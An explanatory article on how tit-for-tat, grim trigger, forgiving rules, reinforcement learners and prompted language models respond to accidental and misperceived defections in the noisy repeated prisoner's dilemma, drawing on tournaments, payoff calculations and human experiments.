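# Accidental and misperceived defections: how prompted language models and reinforcement learners reciprocate under noise

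## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its two kinds of error

Two software agents have both cooperated in the first ten rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In round 11 the first agent chooses "cooperate" again, but a fault changes its move to "defect". The second agent loses points and sees a defection on the record, with no sign that it was an accident. Its move in round 12 and the first agent's reply determine whether the fault disrupts cooperation for one round or for most of the game.

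The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which researchers have used since the 1950s to study how players who care only about their own score can come to cooperate. Errors like the one in round 11 have their own literature because they are common in the situations the game represents. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, give the example of an e-mail that goes unanswered because a local network has failed, when the sender can see only that no reply came. Researchers now study the same problem with artificial players. Some are prompted models, which are language models that play from instructions and a written history. Others are reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn a rule from the points they earn.

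### The game and its payoffs

In each round, each player chooses whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Hutter (2023) calls these values conventional in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and many experiments use them.

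In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes the players' incentives because defecting now can lose a player the partner's future cooperation. Suppose that after every round there is a 70% chance of another, and that the partner cooperates until it meets one defection and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, for an expected total of 10. A player who defects at once gets 5 points now and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of about 7.3. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, give the general condition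 for the threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation. With these payoffs, the chance of another round has to exceed one half. If the players took turns exploiting each other, each would average only 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

This argument holds only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even with an uncertain ending, repetition makes reciprocity possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game is likely to last, because neither gains by changing its rule alone.

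### Implementation errors and perception errors

An implementation error, or tremble, happens when a player intends one move but the game carries out the other, and both players see the move actually made. A perception error happens when the game carries out the intended move but the partner sees the opposite. "Intended" here means only that the player's rule or output selected the move before any noise acted on it. The noise rate, ε, is the probability in each round that noise flips a given move or that the partner misreads it.

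Round 11 can go wrong in either way. Call the agents A and B, and write each agent's record with its own move first.

| | Implementation error | Perception error |
|---|---|---|
| A intends | C | C |
| A's move as carried out | D | C |
| B's move as carried out | C | C |
| A's record of the round | DC | CC |
| B's record of the round | CD | CD |

After the implementation error, A has 5 points and B has none. Their records agree on both moves, but only A has the information that its defection was an accident. If B defects in round 12, A can therefore recognise that move as a response to the accident. B sees only that A defected, and has to weigh whether A did so deliberately or by mistake.

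How B should weigh them depends on what it believed before the defection. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, treat this as a conditional probability problem. Suppose the noise rate is 10% and ten good rounds have left B 95% sure that A would intend to cooperate in round 11. After B sees the defection, the probability that A meant to cooperate is still about 68%. If B had been only 80% sure beforehand, it would be about 31%. An accident is the more likely explanation only when B's prior confidence exceeds one minus the noise rate, here 90%, so B can reasonably excuse a defection by an old partner that it would see as an attack from a new one.

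The perception error is harder to resolve because it leaves the agents with different records. A's record reads CC, so A has no reason to suspect an error. B's record reads CD. If B defects in round 12, it is responding to a defection that A never made, and A sees its partner defect after eleven rounds of mutual cooperation. Each agent's record now shows the other as the first to defect, and neither shows that B misperceived a move. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, a study of how groups recover from mistakes, describes this as a "disagreement between the players' history profiles". A memory error has the same effect. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* models players who recall a partner's cooperation as a defection, which again alters only one record.

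Perception errors need careful setup because a player's score can reveal what its partner actually did. B cooperated in round 11, so a payoff of 3 would show B that A had cooperated too, whatever B thought it saw. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment with people by making each player's payoff depend on the player's own choice and the signal received about the partner, which was wrong 10% of the time. In one version both players saw both signals, so they shared one record of the game, even when it was wrong. In another, each saw only the signal about the partner, so a misreading could make their records differ, although the signals were no noisier. The participants cooperated at comparable rates in both versions, but they used less forgiving strategies when the signals were private.

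Experiments with trembles also differ in whether players learn that noise changed their own move. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, told participants whenever this happened but never told them when noise had changed their partner's move, as in the account of A and B above. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave language models a history of executed moves only, which showed neither player's intended move. If a model selected "cooperate" and noise flipped the move, the next round's history listed the model as having chosen to defect.

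Errors accumulate quickly even at noise rates that look small. At 10%, the rate that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used, 19% of rounds contain at least one flipped move, and a 30-round game contains six flipped moves on average. The ten clean rounds at the start of the example would occur only about 12% of the time at that rate, compared with 82% at a rate of 1%.

### Writing a strategy as four numbers

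Many of the strategies in this field depend only on the previous round. Such a memory-one strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes, in the order (CC, CD, DC, DD). The player's own move comes first, so a round that one player records as CD is DC to the other. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). The entries for CC and DC are 1 because the partner cooperated in those rounds. If every entry is 0 or 1, there are sixteen such strategies, and a separate entry can give the opening move.

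Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that trembles make a fixed rule behave as though the player were mixing its moves at random. At a noise rate of 10%, tit-for-tat's four probabilities of cooperating become (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). Noise also makes the opening move irrelevant to the long-run average, because the pair will eventually pass through all four outcomes wherever they began.

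### Defections that resemble trembles

Some unexpected defections are not errors. A player may follow a rule that is random by design, such as cooperating with probability 0.9 regardless of what has happened. A language model may select different moves on different runs because of its sampling temperature. A reinforcement learner explores, making random moves to find out what they earn. A partner sees only the executed move, so it cannot distinguish any of these from a tremble after one defection. Experimenters can do so if they log the selected move before the noise acts.

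Over many rounds, a partner can better distinguish a random defector from a tit-for-tat player with 10% noise. The tit-for-tat player cooperates 90% of the time after the partner cooperates and 10% of the time after the partner defects, while the random defector cooperates 90% of the time after either. The two behave identically as long as the partner cooperates, so the difference shows only after the partner defects, deliberately or by accident. But a player built to play (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) would behave exactly like the noisy tit-for-tat player, and the partner could not tell them apart from their moves over any number of rounds.

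The rate of defection is another clue. Hutter counts how often the opponent has defected after a cooperative move and checks whether noise alone could explain the count. With 10% noise and 100 cooperative moves, noise should produce about 10 defections, with a standard deviation of about 3. Hutter's strategy keeps cooperating while the count is less than two standard deviations above the expected number, so it would excuse 15 defections but not 16. The test misses an opponent who defects on purpose at about the noise rate. Hutter accepts this because the share of defections that can go undetected shrinks as the game goes on.

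Temperature is harder to classify. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely piece. At higher settings, any variation arises before the model has settled on a move, so a resulting defection is intended in the sense used above. Tirapongprasert and colleagues kept the two sources of chance separate by sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and then flipping the selected move 10% of the time. Their flips occur at the same rate in every situation, but the effect of sampling depends on how strongly the model favors one move. A model that is nearly certain to cooperate will almost never defect through sampling, while one that is close to indifferent often will. A partner could in principle detect that pattern over many rounds,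 but could not distinguish it from a strategy that mixes its moves by design.

To the partner, exploration is the closest thing to a tremble. In the common scheme that *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) describes, the learner usually takes the move it currently rates highest but sometimes picks a move at random. The probability of a random pick is typically between 1% and 5%, and papers on learning also write it as ε, which can cause confusion. With two moves available, half of the random picks match the move the learner would have made anyway, so 5% exploration looks to the partner like a 2.5% noise rate. If the exploration rate stays constant, the partner cannot tell the two apart.

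### How each kind of player chooses a move

A prompted model chooses by reading and writing text. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Before each move, it received the four payoff combinations in plain sentences, a statement that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after the round, a warning that either player might occasionally take an unintended action, and a list of both players' earlier moves. The prompt asked the model to think step by step and finish with a line naming its action. A program then read that line, applied the noise and added the executed moves to the next prompt. Playing the game does not change the model, so anything it infers about its partner has to come from the prompt and the habits it acquired in its original training.

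Small choices in the prompt can therefore matter a good deal. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler design. It labelled the moves "F" and "J" to avoid loaded words, set the temperature to 0 and asked for a single token (a short unit of text) as the answer, so the model could not reason in writing. The games lasted ten rounds and had no noise.

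A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of the game and no text to read. In the simplest version, it keeps a table with one number for each move in each situation. If the situation is the outcome of the last round, there are four situations and two moves, hence eight numbers, and each one estimates the total future points that follow from making that move there. After every round the learner compares the old estimate with the points it has just received plus the discounted value of the best move in the situation it has now reached. It then shifts the estimate a small step towards that sum. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the rule, known as Q-learning, as

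new estimate = old estimate + α × (points + δ × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate),

where α sets the size of the step and δ the weight on the future. Suppose that a learner rates defection after mutual cooperation at 20, tries it, and earns 5 points from a partner who cooperated. The new situation is DC, and the learner's best estimate there is 15. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the sum is 5 + 13.5 = 18.5, and the estimate slips from 20 to 19.85. The move earned the highest payoff in the game and still lost a little value, because of where it led.

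The table then gives the learner's strategy as a memory-one rule, which is to play the move with the higher number in each situation. The learner forgives a defection if cooperation has the higher number after CD. Errors and exploration keep returning learners to CD. Without these, two learners that settled into unbroken cooperation would stop visiting it, and their estimates for it would stay where early training left them.

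### Two claims about forgiveness

Experimenters use "forgiveness" to mean more than one behavior. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which means not retaliating against a first defection, from forgiveness in the narrow sense, which means returning to cooperation after a punishment. Their human participants showed more of both when errors could change players' moves. Where the payoffs supported cooperation, participants cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Once cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18–33% of the following rounds, compared with 6–28% without errors.

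Prompted language models are often described as grim and unforgiving players. This claim comes largely from Akata and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. The design limits how far this result generalises, because the partner's defection was not an error and a game of known length already favours defection. GPT-4 also resumed cooperating in round 3 when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. But the description has persisted with newer models and noisier games. Tirapongprasert and colleagues call their neutral Gemma player a "grim retaliator" when it cannot send messages.

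The other claim is that training with errors teaches strategies to forgive. Some of its appeal comes from tournaments. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against a large library of opponents. A table with one round of memory, trained without noise, became the one-step version of grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. In a tournament where 5% of moves were flipped, two strategies trained with noise finished second and third, behind a hand-written program designed to cope with errors. Another strategy trained with noise did worse than some trained without it. A strategy can also score well in a noisy tournament by exploiting weak opponents, so a high score does not show that it forgives. Harper and colleagues also searched for strategies with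 evolutionary and particle-swarm methods, which select among whole strategies, whereas the learner above updates the value of each move.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the claim. Mahadew and Shock point out that the usual learner's situations consist of executed moves, so its table cannot represent a partner who meant to cooperate and failed. They expect such a learner to retaliate too much. But a learner can stop retaliating without representing intentions if it learns, over enough rounds, that cooperating after CD earns more than defecting. Whether cooperating earns more depends on how its partner responds.

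## What one mistaken defection does to tit-for-tat, grim trigger and forgiving rules

In the simplest case, agents A and B follow the same rule and cooperate for ten rounds, then one error occurs in round 11. The table shows their actual moves in rounds 11 to 14 if there are no further errors, with A's move first.

| Rule that both agents follow | After a tremble by A | After B misreads A |
|---|---|---|
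| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD | CC, CD, DC, CD |
| Grim trigger | DC, CD, DD, DD | CC, CD, DD, DD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC, CC | CC, CD, DD, CC |
| Tit-for-two-tats | DC, CC, CC, CC | CC, CC, CC, CC |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC, CD, CC, CC | CC, CD, DC, CD |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one possible course) | DC, CD, CC, CC | CC, CD, CC, CC |

### After one tremble

Under tit-for-tat, in round 12 B copies A's defection from round 11, while A copies the cooperation it saw from B. They then take turns retaliating, and Hutter notes that this alternation lasts until the next error. If that error turns the next defection into cooperation, both agents cooperate and the retaliation ends. If it turns the next cooperation into defection, both defect until another error occurs.

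Grim trigger does more damage. B defects from round 12 onwards, and A defects in response from round 13. The rule never returns to cooperation, so no later accident can repair this. The one-step version, (1, 0, 0, 0), reaches mutual defection a round sooner because it also defects after its own defection. It can return to cooperation only if noise turns both agents' defections into cooperation in the same round, which happens in one round out of a hundred at a 10% noise rate.

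Win-stay, lose-shift recovers through mutual defection. In round 11 A gets 5 points and B gets 0, so A defects again and B switches to defection. In round 12 both get 1 point, which counts as a bad result under the rule, so both switch back to cooperation in round 13. Recovery takes two rounds, counted from the mistaken defection to the next round of mutual cooperation.

Other rules are more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so B ignores the accident and cooperation resumes after one round. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection it cooperates with a fixed probability, here one third. If B retaliates in round 12, A has the same one-in-three chance of forgiving B in round 13, and this continues until one of them forgives, so recovery takes three rounds on average.

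A player using contrite tit-for-tat tracks both players' standing and defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. Both players begin in good standing. A player loses it by defecting when the rule calls for cooperation, and regains it by cooperating once. After the tremble A is in bad standing, so in round 12 A cooperates and B defects. B's defection is a permitted punishment, so B stays in good standing. A's cooperation restores A's standing, and both cooperate from round 13. Both agents must have seen the original defection, but B doesn't need to know it was an accident.

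The rules also differ in how much a tremble lowers a pair's combined score. A pair gets 6 points in a round when both agents cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. A single tremble therefore reduces the total for a tit-for-two-tats pair by 1 point, a contrite pair by 2, a generous pair by 3 on average, and a win-stay, lose-shift pair by 5. A tit-for-tat pair loses 1 point in every round until the next error, while a grim trigger pair ends up losing 4 points in every round.

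### After one misreading

After a perception error, the first real defection is B's retaliation in round 12. This makes little difference for tit-for-tat and grim trigger, because the retaliation sets off the same sequence as the tremble did. Win-stay, lose-shift also behaves much as before. In round 12, A cooperates because it recorded CC, and B defects because it recorded CD. Both then defect in round 13 and return to cooperation in round 14.

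Tolerant rules do better after a misperception than after a tremble. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the single apparent defection, so B's mistake doesn't affect the game. Generous tit-for-tat has a one-in-three chance of the same outcome, and its expected loss falls from 3 points to 2.

Contrition fails completely because each agent's own record justifies every defection it makes. B's record puts A in bad standing, so B defects in round 12 and counts this as a permitted punishment. A's record shows no offence by A, so A treats B's defection as unprovoked, puts B in bad standing and punishes it in round 13. But B restored A to good standing after seeing it cooperate in round 12, so B cooperates in round 13 and sees A's punishment as a new offence. The two agents then alternate defections exactly as tit-for-tat players do.

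If misreadings are the only errors, contrite tit-for-tat is the same rule as tit-for-tat. A player whose moves always come out as intended never loses good standing in its own record, so it never has a punishment to accept and defects whenever it sees its partner defect. Contrition works only when both players can agree on who wronged whom, though their shared record need not be accurate. In the version of Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment where both players saw both signals, a player could have known that its cooperation had registered as a defection, and could have accepted the punishment for it.

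### Long-run payoffs

In a noisy game, errors recur, often before the players have recovered from the last one. The standard way to calculate the long-run payoff is to list the probability of moving from each outcome to each other outcome, then work out how often the pair visits each one. For two tit-for-tat players at a noise rate of 10%, the probabilities are as follows.

| Last round | Next round CC | Next round CD | Next round DC | Next round DD |
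|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| CD | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| DC | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| DD | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

In the second row, the previous outcome is CD, so A intends to defect and B intends to cooperate. Both moves come out as intended with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives DC. Noise flips only A's move with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives CC. The other probabilities are calculated the same way.

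Each column of the table adds up to 1. If all four outcomes are equally likely in one round, the probability of CC in the next is ¼ × (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) = ¼, and the same holds for the other three outcomes. The probabilities therefore stay at one quarter once they reach it, and they approach it from any starting point because noise makes every outcome reachable. A player's average payoff is then ¼ × (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) = 2.25. A different noise rate changes the entries in the table but not the column totals, so the average payoff is 2.25 at any positive noise rate below one half.

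In the long run, 1% noise does as much harm as 10%, because when errors are rarer, so are the further errors that could end a dispute. The damage takes longer at the lower rate. Two tit-for-tat players who begin by intending to cooperate each cooperate in round t with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t, where ε is the noise rate. At 10% noise, this probability falls to 55% by round 10. At 1% noise, it is still 91% in round 10 and reaches 57% only in round 100. The long-run figure therefore overstates the harm in a short game with little noise.

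Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, find a similarly abrupt change when noise rises above zero in populations where players tend to imitate successful neighbours. They consider all deterministic rules based only on the partner's last move. Repeating the game makes it considerably easier for cooperation to spread among players with these rules when there are no errors, but any errors at all remove this advantage over a one-shot game.

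The next table gives long-run payoffs for the other rules, calculated by the same method with a 10% noise rate. The second column shows what each player earns against a copy of itself when moves tremble. The third shows what each earns against a copy when players misread each other's moves instead, with payoffs based on the actual moves and hidden during play. The last column shows what a persistent defector, whose own moves also tremble, earns against each rule.

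| Rule | Two copies, trembles | Two copies, misreadings | Persistent defector's score, trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.89 | 3.00 | 4.41 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.87 | 2.98 | 1.88 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.81 | 2.25 | 1.64 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one third) | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.54 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.85 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| One-step grim trigger | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
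| Always defect | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

The order of the second column largely follows from how many points each rule loses per tremble. Each player in a pair makes an error in a tenth of rounds, so a rule that loses 2 points per tremble should earn each player about 0.2 points less than the 3 points from unbroken cooperation. Contrite tit-for-tat earns 2.81, close to this estimate. Win-stay, lose-shift loses 5 points per tremble but earns 2.60 rather than the estimated 2.50, because some errors happen when cooperation has already broken down and do less additional harm.

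The table omits full grim trigger because once both players have seen a defection, they behave exactly like players who always defect. Their long-run payoff is then 1.29 under trembles and 1.00 under misreadings. It is higher under trembles because trembles cause some accidental cooperation.

Kim and colleagues calculate how often each outcome occurs for all sixteen deterministic memory-one rules, in the limit where trembles become very rare. Only three rules keep two copies in mutual cooperation nearly all the time: always cooperate; win-stay, lose-shift; and (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after mutual defection.

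### The cost of forgiving

Unconditional cooperation does best in self-play, but a persistent defector can exploit it. As the last column of the table shows, the defector earns 4.41 points a round against a player who always cooperates, far more than the cooperator could earn with anyone.

Generous tit-for-tat limits this loss through its probability of forgiving, g. There are two ways to exploit the rule, and each puts a ceiling on g. The first is to defect once and then cooperate again. The defection earns T instead of R, a gain of T − R. With probability 1 − g the partner retaliates in the next round, and the player gets S instead of R. The defection fails to pay as long as (1 − g)(R − S) is greater than T − R. The second way is to defect in every round. The partner then forgives with probability g each time, and the defector averages gT + (1 − g)P, which has to stay below R. Together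 these conditions give the greatest safe level of generosity:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Here T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first term is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. Hutter credits generous tit-for-tat to Molander's 1985 paper on the optimal level of generosity.

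When the rule's chance of forgiving a defection is between one third and one half, a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation can exploit it, but one who always defects cannot. This middle range disappears in some games. Kim and colleagues examine one where cooperating takes c points from a player and gives the partner 1 point, whatever the partner does. The best reply to a rule like this is to always cooperate if the rule's probability of cooperating is more than c higher after cooperation than after defection. If the difference is less than c, the best reply is to always defect.

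The formula also assumes that errors are rare. At 10% noise, a generosity of one third is too high, because noise weakens the connection between a player's move and the partner's response. The generous partner now cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 37% of the time after defection, instead of 100% and 33%. A player who always tries to cooperate averages 2.72 against it, while one who always tries to do the opposite of its own previous move averages 2.82. The partner would have to cut its generosity to about 0.23 to remove this advantage. Two copies of this less generous strategy would then earn 2.67 each instead of 2.74.

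Tit-for-two-tats does well enough against a persistent defector, who goes unpunished for the first two rounds and after that gains only from errors. It is more vulnerable to a player who alternates between defection and cooperation. Such a player never defects twice in a row, so in a game without errors it never provokes retaliation. It would earn 5 and 3 points in alternate rounds, an average of 4, while its partner would average 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues cite this alternating strategy as the reason tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any version of their experiment.

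Win-stay, lose-shift is generous to defectors for a different reason. After a round of mutual defection it tries cooperation again, and a persistent defector exploits every attempt. With 10% noise, the defector earns 2.85 and the win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0.85. A second win-stay, lose-shift player would earn only 2.60 in the defector's place, so the rule is not stable at these payoffs. *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (Kraines and Kraines, 1995) studies a family of similar rules that adjust their probability of cooperating step by step. These rules achieve mutual cooperation with a wide variety of partners, though some partners can exploit them to some extent. Versions that learn much faster than the rest of the population tend to overreact.

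Tit-for-tat loses little to a defector, but it is indirectly vulnerable to defection. Against a tit-for-tat player at 10% noise, always cooperating earns 2.64, compared with 2.25 for playing tit-for-tat, because an unconditional cooperator never prolongs a dispute. Kim and colleagues confirm that always cooperating is the best deterministic memory-one reply to tit-for-tat when errors are rare. If players keep switching to whatever works best, tit-for-tat can therefore give way to unconditional cooperation, to which the best reply is always to defect.

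### Noisy tournaments

In most games, a rule's opponent is neither an exact copy of it nor a pure defector. Tit-for-tat became famous through tournaments, which test a rule against a mix of opponents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two round-robin contests, and tit-for-tat won both. He published the results in 1980.

Neither contest included noise. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the second contest's original code and reran it with and without noise. Without noise, tit-for-tat still finished first of 63, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. With a 1% chance that noise would flip each move, tit-for-tat fell to 28th place and average cooperation fell to 65%. The new winner had finished 47th in the original contest. Otto Borufsen's program, which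 had originally finished third, stayed in the top ten. It plays much like tit-for-tat but includes routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection.

Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have added some form of error correction if the rules had mentioned noise. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead without noise when Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies to the field. It came 57th of 272 without noise, 70th with 1% noise and 69th with 5%. Some of the more elaborate entries from 1980 did much better in this larger field, and the best of them finished fifth at 1% noise and third at 5%.

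In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three remedies: generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift. According to Hutter's account, they tested each against the 63 programs from the second contest at a noise rate of 1%. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat performed strongly, but win-stay, lose-shift performed poorly.

Two years earlier, Nowak and Sigmund had judged win-stay, lose-shift more favourably in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). In their evolutionary simulations, mutation introduced new probabilistic rules, selection favoured the successful ones, and win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well. The two results are compatible because a successful rule in an evolving population increasingly meets copies of itself, and win-stay, lose-shift does much better with its copies than tit-for-tat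 does with its own. In a fixed field, win-stay, lose-shift keeps meeting programs that exploit its offers of cooperation, even if those programs do badly overall.

Contests held in 2004 and 2005 for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work included noisy versions with a 10% error rate. Hutter describes two of the best performers. When Omega tit-for-tat detects alternating retaliation, it cooperates twice in a row to break the pattern. It defects for the rest of the game if the opponent's play looks too random. DBS, by Au and Nau, builds a model of its opponent. It looks for fixed patterns, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation, and ignores occasional departures from them because they may be noise. It then searches five moves ahead for its best move against that model.

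DBS therefore forgives only some opponents. It excuses an isolated defection by an opponent with a good record, and it can exploit an opponent that never retaliates. It was the hand-written program that finished ahead of the trained strategies in Harper and colleagues' tournament with 5% noise. In their tournament without noise, it came 12th of 176.

Hutter later tested strategies against 239 opponents in games of 400 rounds, with noise rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Among existing strategies, DBS was the strongest at every rate above zero. Hutter's own forgiving rule, which excuses defections as long as noise could explain their number, did better than generous and contrite tit-for-tat but could not compete with the leaders. Combined with a component that models the opponent and adapts, it outperformed every earlier strategy at all four noise rates. The winning programs forgave, but they also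 had to stop forgiving opponents that did not deserve it or that they could exploit at no risk.

Glynatsi and Knight (2020) report results in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that are harder to reconcile with the case for forgiveness. They simulated 45,686 tournaments of several types with random selections from 195 strategies. In the noisy tournaments, they drew the error rate at random between 0 and 1. Because a program with an error rate above 0.5 mostly does the opposite of what its rule specifies, they also ranked strategies separately for the 5,661 noisy tournaments with error rates below 0.5. Grim trigger comes fourth in this ranking and always defecting comes fifteenth, while DBS is not among the top fifteen.

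The amount of noise probably explains much of this. Error rates were spread evenly between 0 and 50%, so about half of these tournaments had more than 25% noise. At the usual payoffs, once noise exceeds about 22%, always cooperating is no longer the best reply even to tit-for-tat, because the partner's response depends too little on what the player does. A forgiving rule then has little cooperation to protect. The result is still a useful warning against assuming that more noise always calls for more forgiveness, since errors make forgiveness valuable only up to the point where they make defection hard to deter.

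Rankings also depend on who else takes part. Glynatsi and Knight recall that in 2004 a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another, most of which sacrificed their own scores to raise those of a chosen few. The team took the top three places. Every tournament has a milder form of this problem, since a rule that exploits weak programs does better when the field contains many of them. Knight and colleagues observe that cooperating slightly less than the average entrant tends to help in noisy contests. The winner of their rerun at 1% noise cooperated 61% of the time, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. They also endorse the advice of an earlier study of winning strategies to be generous when there is noise and to adapt to how cooperative the field is.

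### How people respond to the same errors

Fudenberg and colleagues provide a human baseline from an experiment in which 384 people played a series of repeated games with changing partners. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the version. In most sessions noise flipped one move in eight, but some sessions of the version with the highest benefit had fewer errors or none.

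The table compares those sessions, using each person's last four games. As before, leniency means not punishing a partner's first defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after a punishment.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Leniency and forgiveness stopped rising as errors became more frequent. Both were lower at an error rate of one in eight moves than at one in sixteen, although the difference in leniency was only marginally significant and the difference in forgiveness was not statistically significant. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. Overall cooperation held up well at one error in sixteen moves and fell sharply at one in eight.

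Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the mix of strategies that best accounted for participants' moves. With the highest benefit and one error in eight, they estimated that only 7% of participants played tit-for-tat and 4% played ordinary grim trigger. About 20% played tit-for-two-tats, and another 21% used variants that waited for two or three defections in a row before a short punishment. A further 16% used lenient forms of grim trigger, which also wait for two or three bad rounds but then never cooperate again. A test that recorded only reactions to a first defection would not have distinguished these players from those who waited as long but punished briefly. Many participants explained afterwards that they had excused a partner's first defection because it might have been an error.

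Win-stay, lose-shift, which theorists had favoured, was absent from the estimates for every version of the game with one error in eight, including the version with the highest benefit, where it is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each rule would have scored against the actual mix of players in that version. Tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points a game, the most of any rule that people used. Tit-for-tat would have earned 29.0, win-stay, lose-shift 25.4 and grim trigger 24.0. Always defecting would have earned 21.0, yet 23% of participants did it. A variant of tit-for-two-tats that opens with a defection would have earned slightly more than the ordinary one, but nobody appears to have used it.

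The advantage of tit-for-two-tats over tit-for-tat is small here, much smaller than in the long-run table, partly because games of about eight rounds leave little time for a retaliation spiral to develop. The value of tolerance also depended on the payoffs. When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, the only equilibrium was for everyone to defect, and always defecting was the most common and most profitable rule.

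In 2016, Camerer and colleagues repeated part of Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment in a project to check economics findings, and the main result held up. In a related experiment, Rand and Fudenberg kept the noise but let players see which move their partner had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise. Most participants responded only to the intended move, and they used simpler rules that looked back over fewer rounds. Much of the tolerance in the original experiment therefore seems to have been a response to not knowing whether a defection was deliberate.

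## Whether prompted language models forgive a single defection

Many people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment excused a partner's first defection, but GPT-4 did not in the test that gave prompted models their reputation for being unforgiving.

### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest (preprint 2023; *Nature Human Behaviour* 2025). Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. A player who defected alone got 10, and the other got 0. The prompt stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves and scores.

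GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the next nine rounds, scoring 90 points. It would have scored 72 by cooperating throughout. Refusing to forgive scored higher because the program always cooperated after its single defection, whatever GPT-4 did. If the program had instead copied GPT-4's previous move after that defection, GPT-4 would have scored only 50 points with its nine defections, and still 72 with steady cooperation.

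GPT-4 seems to have been responding to its partner's first defection rather than simply exploiting a harmless partner. In another of Akata and colleagues' games, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, although defecting would have earned more.

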